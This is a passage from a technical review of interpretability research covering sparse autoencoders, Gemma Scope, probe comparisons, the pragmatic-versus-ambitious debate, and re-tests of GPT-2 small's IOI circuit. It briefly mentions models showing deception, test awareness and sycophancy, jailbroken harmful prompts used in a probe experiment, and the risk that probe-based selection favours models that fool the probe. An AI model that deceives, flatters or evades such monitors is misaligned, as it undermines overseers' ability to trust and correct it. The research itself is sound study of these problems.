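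*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) later challenged this picture. A phrase could move a point between two corners by shifting its position on the circle, or by shifting the activations for all seven days in the same direction. The researchers collected 49,678 passages of web text that end in a weekday and replaced the last word of each with every weekday in turn, to see how the same context affected all seven. They favored a description in terms of separate spokes.

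An SAE can still represent the seven days of the week by giving each its own latent, but a list of those latents does not show that they form a circle or which day comes next. Researchers have to look for that arrangement separately. A plan to understand a model by listing its latents could therefore miss how they fit together, even if the list were complete.

### Gemma Scope

Most of these studies used small or old models, partly because training SAEs for a newer one took a lot of compute. Groups that had the compute usually covered a single layer, often of a model whose weights were not public. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for the weeks-old Gemma 2 models, so that other researchers would not have to train their own.

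| Model | Layers covered | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | about 16,000 and 65,000; up to 1 million at selected layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | about 16,000 and 131,000; up to 1 million at selected layers |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22 and 34 of 46 | about 131,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to follow instructions | 9, 20 and 31 of 42 | about 16,000 and 131,000 |

For the first two models, every layer has separate SAEs for its attention output, MLP output and residual stream. The other two have SAEs only for the residual stream. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. Most come in several versions that allow more or fewer active latents, which brings the number of SAEs to more than 2,000.

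The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk because storing them was much cheaper than running Gemma again for each new SAE. Activations for 8 billion tokens at a single position in one layer of the 9B model filled about 100 tebibytes. Few university groups could have paid for this, which is one reason that open weights alone don't make a model easy to study.

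Outsiders could download the SAEs under a license that permits almost any use, or browse the latents on Neuronpedia without writing code. Since the release covered every layer of two models, researchers could trace a circuit from input to output, as Marks and colleagues had done in a model with 70 million parameters. The SAEs also worked on versions of the models trained to follow instructions. On answers written by the instruction-trained 9B model, SAEs trained on the base model increased the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the instruction-trained model. Among the collections of text tested, the SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems. They did worst on European Parliament proceedings in many languages, probably because their training text was mostly English.

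Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders on GPT-2 small did at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active latents. This result did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs did. Lieberum and colleagues could not tell whether the reason was the model's size, its different kind of MLP layer, the training method or a mistake in one team's code. Google later included transcoders again in Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

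Lieberum and colleagues wrote that researchers did not agree on how to measure the quality of an SAE, and they published a list of open problems. Several were basic questions, such as whether SAEs find the concepts a model really uses and how much they miss. They also asked for practical tasks for comparing SAEs fairly with simpler methods, and SAEs later did worse in several such comparisons.

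## Tests of sparse autoencoders and a change of strategy, 2024 to 2025

Nobody has a list of the features that GPT-2 small or Gemma 2 uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against one. At first they mostly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt a model's activations, how few latents it needed, and how well a language model could describe those latents. An SAE can do well on all of these measures and still miss what the model computes. Because the models and many of the SAEs were public, people who had trained neither could run stricter tests. They compared latents with features they already knew about, and on practical tasks they compared SAEs with methods that needed much less compute.

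### The IOI circuit as an answer key

Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small offered the nearest thing to an answer key, since Wang and colleagues had already worked out what information each class of heads handles. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described every prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. They then built a dictionary by hand, using these labels. The vector for a value *v*, such as "the indirect object is Mary", is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

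$$u_v = \text{mean}(a \mid v) - \text{mean}(a)$$

Adding three such vectors to the overall average approximates a head's activation well. To change "Mary" to "Anna" inside the model, the team subtracted one vector and added another. For each edit, they checked whether the model predicted the same token as when they copied in the real activation from a prompt about Anna. Edits made with the labeled dictionary matched that prediction more than 80% of the time in every part of the circuit they tested.

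The team trained SAEs on the same activations, some on IOI prompts and some on general web text. For each edit, a search chose the latents that brought the activation closest to the target, regardless of their meaning, so an SAE could not fail merely because its features differed from those a person would choose. Changing up to six latents in the SAEs trained on IOI prompts could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. In the SAEs trained on web text, it often took 32 or more changes to produce a noticeable effect, and by then the edit could replace almost the entire reconstruction.

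As a baseline, the team trained SAEs on IOI prompts with the latents' directions frozen at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on IOI prompts, so learned directions help. But the SAEs with frozen directions did about as well as SAEs trained on web text, which researchers would use to explore a model without a task in mind.

Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, and Makelov titled a June 2024 follow-up *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, so the gap may have come partly from these particular SAEs. Many of their latents still had clear interpretations that fit the known roles of the heads, and keeping only the clearest ones often preserved much of the model's performance.

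The study also found that SAEs can miss important features. The queries of name mover 10.0 contain both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet SAEs trained on these queries learned latents for many individual indirect objects but few for individual subjects, whose vectors are slightly shorter. When the team shrank the vectors for the indirect objects, more latents for subjects appeared. Makelov and colleagues called this feature occlusion. SAE training favors reconstructing the large parts of an activation, but a small part may matter just as much to the model's answer.

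### Latents with hidden exceptions

A latent that seems to detect a property can also miss some instances of it. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues tested for such exceptions using an unambiguous property, the first letter of a word, with linear classifiers trained on that property as the reference. Some latents that seemed to mean "begins with S" stayed off for particular words, such as "short", because a more specific latent for the word encoded its first letter instead. The researchers called this "feature absorption".

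The sparsity penalty encourages feature absorption. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs the activation exactly, at a total strength of 2. If the latent for "short" instead points diagonally between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, but the "begins with S" latent no longer activates on "short". Penalties that count active latents favor the same solution, because it uses one latent instead of two. This is a serious flaw for safety work, because a latent for deception with a few unknown exceptions might miss the cases that matter.

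An SAE's dictionary also depends on its random initialization. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from the same model, changing only the initialization. In one comparison, on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents per SAE, only about 30% of the latents appeared in both dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues had hoped that SAEs would find much the same features in different transformers, but here even two SAEs trained on a single transformer found largely different features. A dictionary can still be useful if it is one of many possible ones, but it cannot be the definitive list of the model's features.

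Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded in March 2025 that SAEs were far from finding a canonical set of concepts, and doubted whether such a set exists. But they considered some of the flaws fixable. Matryoshka SAEs, which use a fairly small change to the training objective, had already reduced absorption substantially.

### SAEs on transformers that had learned nothing

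Automated interpretability scores should be lower for an untrained network than for a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia suited the test because EleutherAI had published each model's weights from before the first training step.

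| Version of the model | Token embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | trained | random, matched to the trained weights in mean and variance |
| Fully randomized | random, matched in the same way | random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | as before training | as before training |
| Control | a new random vector each time a token appears | trained |

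The team trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens for each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of each sampled latent, then used it to judge whether markings in other passages correctly showed where the latent was active. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment.

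The control scored close to 0.5, as expected. In many settings, however, the randomized models scored about as well as the trained one. The difference was clearer in the smallest model and narrowed as the models grew, which explains why Bricken and colleagues could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a shuffled one. Reconstruction measures were also similar.

The randomized models' latents were simpler. Most responded to one token or a few in both early and late layers, while the trained models' latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Random weights still pass on information about which token came in, so an SAE can find a latent for a single word, and a language model can describe that latent perfectly. The usual score does not distinguish it from a latent for an abstract idea. Heap and colleagues still consider such scores useful, but argue that a high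 average score does not by itself guarantee that an SAE has found learned features. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find such features.

Artificial data allows a more direct check because the experimenter chooses the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance in the data. Language models may differ from such data, but the result confirms that an SAE can reconstruct data well while learning mostly wrong features.

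### SAEs against simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary might still be the best tool available for a practical job. One such job is detecting a concept in a model's activations, for which the usual tool is a linear probe. The researcher collects activations *x* from labeled examples and fits a direction *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$w \cdot x + b$$

is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. A probe built on an SAE does the same with the strengths of the latents, and a sparse one uses only a few of them.

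Kantamneni and Engels (2025) compared SAE probes with baselines in ordinary conditions and in difficult ones where SAEs might have an advantage, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. The SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines. Smith and colleagues compared these results with their own and wrote that SAE probes did better only rarely, when many labels were wrong or possibly when data was scarce.

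How well SAEs appeared to perform depended heavily on the baseline. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, says the researchers "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. In one case, an SAE latent for grammatical correctness revealed many wrong labels in a well-known dataset, but simple methods without SAEs could also find poor data. Similarly, Marks and colleagues had used SHIFT to remove gender bias from a classifier, but deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

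Smith and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison on a safety problem, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. They expected a probe using only a few SAE latents to generalize better than a linear probe because it would be less able to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from the HarmBench collection and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (text intended to trick a model into complying) to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The team used another 3,850 prompts, from different collections and with different jailbreaks and alterations, to test whether a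 probe had learned to detect harmful intent or just the quirks of its training data.

| Probe on layer 20 | Familiar kinds of prompts | New kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC above 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | much worse, even on the training set | below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the linear probe |

This was the opposite of what the team had predicted. In case the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, the team trained them further on chats, which closed only about half the gap. The team also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUROC was lower than that of a probe fitted to the real activations, by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones, so the reconstruction had lost information that helps a probe generalize.

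Other groups found SAEs weak at changing a model's behavior. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared ways of steering the text of Gemma 2 2B and 9B toward a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. Adding a direction from an SAE to the model's activations as it writes was not competitive. Smith and colleagues also cite poor results on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

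Smith and colleagues did not think any one of these failures was decisive, since each task might be a poor fit for SAEs. They worried more about how hard it was to find tasks where SAEs outperformed other methods. The team stopped prioritizing fundamental SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool.

### What SAEs were still good for

SAEs helped most when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting them. They corrected the data before running the comparison, which meant the linear probes also benefited from what the SAEs had revealed. They suspected that a simpler method would have found the problem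 too. Kantamneni and Engels had uncovered such flaws by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

This use does not require a current model. The researcher is studying the dataset, so they can use SAEs for Gemma 2 to find a flaw in data meant for a much larger model that has no SAEs.

SAEs also revealed unexpected features of models. Researchers studying why models make things up found latents that seemed to indicate whether the model knew facts about a person or thing, a distinction the SAE had not been trained to find. Strengthening the right latents made a model invent an answer it would otherwise have declined to give, or decline a simple question it could have answered. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said that SAEs are good for generating hypotheses about a model but perform worse than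 linear probes and steering vectors when the researcher already has a concept in mind.

### The tool or the models

The comparisons mostly suggest that these failures came from using SAEs, rather than from the old public models having little left to find. Gemma 2 and GPT-2 small both held the relevant information in a simple form, but the SAEs failed to isolate it. In Gemma 2, a linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, while SAE probes did worse on the same activations. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues could edit a name by swapping one labeled vector for another, but not by changing a handful of latents in SAEs trained on web text.

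Losing to a probe is weaker evidence against an SAE when the task is detecting harmful intent than when it is detecting names. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 may have no single concept of harmful intent. The probe would then be combining many concepts, and even a perfect SAE might lose to it because of the choice of task. What counts as harmful also depends on the people who wrote the labels.

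Probes and labeled dictionaries also do not show that the models contain much else to find. Makelov and colleagues knew which attributes to use because Wang and colleagues had already traced the circuit, and a linear probe shows that information is present but not how the model computed it. The tests therefore show that SAEs missed things people already knew how to look for, but they reveal little about whether a better tool would uncover deeper mechanisms in the same models.

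Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published on December 1, 2025, falls between the two readings. In this view, networks have some legible structure that shows the main factors behind their behavior, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. The field has had success with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. If this is right, a better tool than SAEs could find more in GPT-2 small and still leave much of the model unexplained.

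### The case against the whole program

Some critics objected to mechanistic interpretability in general, not only to SAEs. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compared neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking individual molecules. They also argued that if an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph, could capture what a frontier model does, the model would not have needed terabytes of weights.

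This argument is strongest against the goal of understanding an entire model at once. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave one answer needs to understand only the part that produced it. But Hendrycks and Hiscott add that short explanations work by leaving out exceptions, and that the dangerous behavior may be among them. The three-step explanation of the IOI circuit has this weakness, because it gives no answer when both names repeat, yet GPT-2 small usually still gives the right one a higher probability.

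Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, including techniques for image models that looked convincing but later failed basic checks. In one 2020 test, maps meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on barely changed when researchers randomized some of its layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". When they wrote, DeepMind had deprioritized only fundamental SAE research, but they report that it had deprioritized mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They prefer to start from patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and to adjust those patterns directly. The success of linear probes on Gemma 2 fits that advice fairly well.

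Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic, and that biologists have not given up on their much harder subject. Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability research has had no practical benefit. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which began in tiny transformers, helped researchers design better state space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer. The discovery made models more capable but did not make them safer.

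Potts largely agrees with the critics on safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or suggested the fix. Potts wrote that August, "I still don't have a success story to point to here." If making a living depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

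### The pragmatic position

By December 2025 Nanda's team had given up on reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons: progress on full understanding had been disappointing, and newer models had begun to show behavior worth investigating in its own right, such as deception and awareness of being tested. Much of that behavior involves long chains of reasoning, randomness and tool use, which methods developed on single next-token predictions handle poorly.

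The team now starts with a problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, then chooses a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that would show progress toward solving that problem. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. A proxy task can still test understanding. For example, a researcher might predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, then test the prediction.

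Their main cautionary example was their own work on SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. They learned much more once they tried to use SAEs for something.

Google DeepMind calls near-complete reverse engineering "far out of reach" and lists obstacles that work on GPT-2 small had already exposed, including superposition, self-repair and persistent error in SAE reconstructions. The team does not rule out overcoming these problems with more time and investment, and it does not want reverse engineering work to stop. It sees this work as one bet among several, but thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on another approach.

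The post also advises against exploring GPT-2 small without a specific purpose. It argues that such models are so far from the frontier that researchers can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". Good projects on them are still possible, but they need a more convincing argument for why the result would matter. By this standard, the low cost of experiments and the large body of earlier results don't justify another study on their own.

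One commenter objected that this way of choosing projects would exclude the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be used for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The team concedes that undirected work may produce more rare breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they believe most interpretability researchers already prefer undirected work, so plenty would continue even after a shift toward practical tasks.

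The blogger Yogesh makes a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Methods that use a model's internals take extra effort, and under the pragmatic approach they compete with methods that don't. Yogesh argues that the research that survives will be whatever improves the measured results, even if it reveals nothing about the model. Nanda's team would answer that a successful prediction is itself evidence of understanding. This only partly answers the objection, because in AxBench prompting beat the alternatives without explaining anything about Gemma 2.

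### The ambitious position

Leo Gao of OpenAI, the first author of the 2024 paper on SAEs for GPT-4, defended the original goal in a personal essay four days after the DeepMind post. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares outside tests of a model to debugging software by printing messages, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture may be wrong. A proper debugger lets a programmer see the faulty assumption directly. Such direct inspection would matter most when two explanations predict the same behavior, for example that a model is well-meaning or that it is only pretending to be.

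Second, Gao argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning in future models. Someone who knows why it works has a better idea of which changes to a model would break it.

Gao argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features, then checks whether the model still performs well. Another is causal scrubbing, the strict test that cut the IOI circuit's score from 87% to 50%. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strongest existing measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually make them stricter. Gao sees this as plenty of room for improvement, though a skeptic could see it as a sign of how little the field has explained.

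As evidence of progress, Gao cites OpenAI's work on networks trained to have very few connections. Some of their circuits need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviors roughly as complex as IOI, whose circuit has 26 whole heads. But these are new models built to be easy to interpret, and Gao only guesses that the method could extend to existing ones. Gao proposes a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 as a next goal, reasoning that this would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

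A commenter doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a network absorbs more detail from the world than any person can hold. Answering a single question with certainty would not be much easier, since one would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter had once hoped for explanations that fell short of proof but were still much more reliable than behavioral tests, and had become less optimistic because of self-repair and negative heads, which researchers learned about largely from GPT-2 small.

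Another commenter defended the ambitious approach because practical methods may only work up to a point. If developers use a probe's reading to decide which models to keep, they also select for models that the probe misreads. A deeper understanding might be harder to fool and would give developers more ways to correct the cause of a problem. The commenter thought the current lines of research could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labor.

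The two camps agree that both kinds of work should continue, but disagree mainly about how to judge results. Gao wants the field to reward explanations that pass stricter tests of faithfulness, even for small models with no practical use. Nanda's team wants reverse engineering to be judged by how well it performs on the same kinds of tasks as other approaches.

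## Re-testing the same circuit, 2023 to 2026

Gao wants the field to reward explanations that pass stricter tests. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 shows how an explanation fares under such tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call it the most studied circuit in any language model. The prompts, the list of 26 heads and GPT-2 small are public, so anyone can check a claim by rerunning the experiment with one thing changed.

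### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Wang and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers which position to avoid, but not how the residual stream encodes that signal. If the signal only has to distinguish the first name from the second, it could lie along a single direction *v*. Researchers can test a direction by patching only that part of an activation:

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

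Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ come from two prompts that differ only in the order of the names, and $v$ has length 1. If the patch makes the model output the wrong name, $v$ seems to encode the position.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this test can mislead. A patch can succeed by combining two directions that the model does not use for the task. The disconnected direction differs between the prompts but has no effect on later parts of the model. The dormant direction would affect later parts but has the same value on both prompts. A patch along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one.

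Their toy example is a network that turns a number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Since the second value is always 0, the output equals *x* and comes entirely from the third. Suppose *x* is 1 in the run being patched and 3 in the other run. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two values changes (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This matches the other run's output, even though the patch didn't change the third value.

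The team then used an optimization method to find directions in GPT-2 small that seem to encode the names' order. They looked in two places just after the S-inhibition heads, at the last token of the prompt.

| What the team patched | Fall in logit difference | Model switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
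| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in that residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The direction in the MLP layer seems to account for almost half of the preference for the right name, but replacing the whole layer slightly improves the model's performance. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the part that has no effect on later layers is removed. It is easy to overestimate a direction's role in an MLP layer because the 3,072 neurons write into only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' space don't affect the layer's output.

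The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, and the team supported it with further experiments on the mechanism. This partly answers the question Wang and colleagues left open. After layer 8, a single direction can supply the information the name movers use to exclude one of the two names.

Makelov and colleagues considered another explanation for the MLP result, in which the layer holds two real signals that normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them. They thought this implausible because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would have to contain such a pair. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a 2024 reply by Wu and other researchers, who argued that such effects can still be meaningful. It also notes that the direction Makelov's team accepted, like the one they rejected, has a larger effect than patching everything at the same place. A larger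 effect is therefore a reason for further checks but not proof of an illusion.

The illusion may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not found them. A ROME edit to a weight matrix is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so it can activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### What the 87% depended on

Miller and colleagues repeated Wang and colleagues' measurement of the IOI circuit's faithfulness, originally 87%, using other reasonable choices for the details of the measurement. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

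Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead cut individual connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. They found this troubling because testing connections matches the original claim most closely. Replacing outputs with values from a single ABC prompt, rather than an average over many, lowered the score. Prompts in the BABA order scored higher than those in the ABBA order. The score also rose with the number of ABC prompts in the average, and the original work had used only about seven per template.

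The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, which gives the lower figure on the real data too. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

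Some of these choices have no correct answer, because they determine what the circuit has to explain. Zero ablation erases the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that compute it. Replacing activations with their averages over ABC prompts preserves that information, so the circuit doesn't need those parts. The 87% figure therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit.

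The type of ablation also affects how automatic searches are scored. Miller and colleagues studied two tiny transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuits were known. Conmy and colleagues had counted a connection as correct if it was necessary under zero ablation, but their search had substituted values from other prompts. When the answer key and the search used the same kind of ablation, all three search methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

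### Several circuits for one behavior

In 2024 Shi and colleagues restated the circuit claim as a set of statistical hypotheses. Their tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior is localized in it, and whether it is minimal. Such tests show how far chance could explain a circuit's score, but another circuit might pass them too. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits can fit the same behavior equally well. This is called non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation.

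In 2022, a 13-head version of the IOI circuit came closer to GPT-2 small's average score than the full 26-head version did. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the published circuit with three that algorithms had found on the same task. One had 402 connections, another had 6,498, and Edge Pruning gave circuits of 256 or 268 depending on the random seed. With mean ablation, all of them chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right.

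Researchers would normally use faithfulness to choose between such candidates. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two equal-sized circuits gets the better faithfulness score. They wrote the published IOI circuit as 963 connections and made altered copies by replacing anywhere from one to 75% of its parts with others chosen at random. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close its output probabilities were to the model's. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often it gave the same answer as the model. The table shows how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched fewer of the model's answers.

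| Values used for the ablated connections | Published circuit against an altered copy | Two altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Average over prompts | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Zero | 3.9% | 19.5% |

When activations were ablated by replacing them with averages, as Wang and colleagues did, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in a third of the comparisons that included the published one. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit's agreement was 6.6 percentage points lower on average. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the test itself. Ablating everything outside a circuit gives the remaining parts unusual inputs, so the score also depends on how well the circuit works with those inputs. From across all their tasks, they picked 100 cases in which the worse circuit persistently scored higher. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed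 the ranking in 96 of them.

However, their measure of which circuit is better is itself an ablation test. It always fills in values from other prompts, which may be one reason it agreed so often with faithfulness measured using that kind of ablation. The percentages show how much reasonable tests disagree, and only indirectly how far each test is from the truth. The published circuit did well, matching 99.00% of the model's answers.

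A circuit's size also depends on how much faithfulness a researcher requires. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens. One copy had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which uses small changes to the token vectors chosen to worsen the model's predictions. Both still chose the right name on more than 99% of IOI prompts. The table gives the number of connections, out of 32,491, that each copy needed to reach a given faithfulness. The figures are approximate because Elimadi tried only certain sizes.

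| Copy | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary copy has the smaller circuit when the circuit must explain 70% of the IOI score, but the larger one when it must explain 90%. Raising the requirement from 85% to 95% expands the ordinary copy's circuit from 3% of its connections to about half. A small circuit can therefore explain most of the IOI score, while the rest depends on a large share of the network.

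### Other ways to phrase the task

Wang and colleagues had tested only two-person sentences of a few similar kinds. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote seven versions of IOI that keep the task but change its form. Some have three people, some use the passive, and some replace the names with single letters. For each version, they ran an automatic search on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of connections. They then tested the resulting circuit on 200 prompts of another version, and counted a failure only if it did worse than that version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

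They compared seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, one version's circuit worked on the other version's prompts but not the reverse, and in the seventh, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. One version's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two may partly overlap. The team searched for new circuits and did not test the published 26 heads, so the result bears more on the idea of a single IOI mechanism than on that particular circuit.

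A circuit can be highly faithful and still combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on an equal mix of two unrelated tasks and found one that was about as faithful to each task as the circuit found for that task alone. The circuit found in 2022 using 15 templates may also combine different mechanisms.

### The model's mistakes

A circuit that explains how a model chooses between two names should choose the wrong name when the model does. Zhang and colleagues needed many prompts to test this, because GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000. With mean ablation, the published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors, choosing the right name on the rest. Ablating with values from another prompt raised the share of reproduced errors to 40.6% but lowered agreement on the prompts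 the model got right to 91.2%.

The researchers then searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position outside the circuit for what it lacked, and added 63 of them. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Its agreement on prompts the model got right fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Making the original circuit favor the subject's name reproduced 20.4%, with the same loss of correct answers. The additions therefore supplied information about which prompts the model gets wrong, and did not just make errors more likely in general.

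Much of that information came from the object in the sentence. The researchers replaced the added heads' outputs at the object's position with those from a copy of the prompt that had "snack" in place of the original object, such as "bone". This corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed undid the correction in 68 of those cases, so the object affects the answer partly through those heads. The name movers then receive a distorted signal about which name to avoid, and copy the subject's name.

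A smaller group of errors began in the first layer, where five heads, including the duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10, change how the model represents the right name where it first appears. This alters the name movers' keys for that name. Copying the altered keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Wang and colleagues had concentrated on the queries, but the keys can still change the outcome in close cases.

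### Why reported accuracies differ

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report a much higher failure rate, with GPT-2 small right on only 79.7% of their 300 prompts. They counted an answer as right only if the first word the model generated was the correct name. Most other studies compare only the two names, so a model that would write "the" or "them" still passes if it gives the correct name, "Mary", a higher probability than "John".

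| Study | What counts as right | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Right name scores above the wrong one | 99.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Right name scores above the wrong one | 99.1% |
| Elimadi, original weights | Right name scores above the wrong one | 99.7% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | First word written is the right name | 79.7% |

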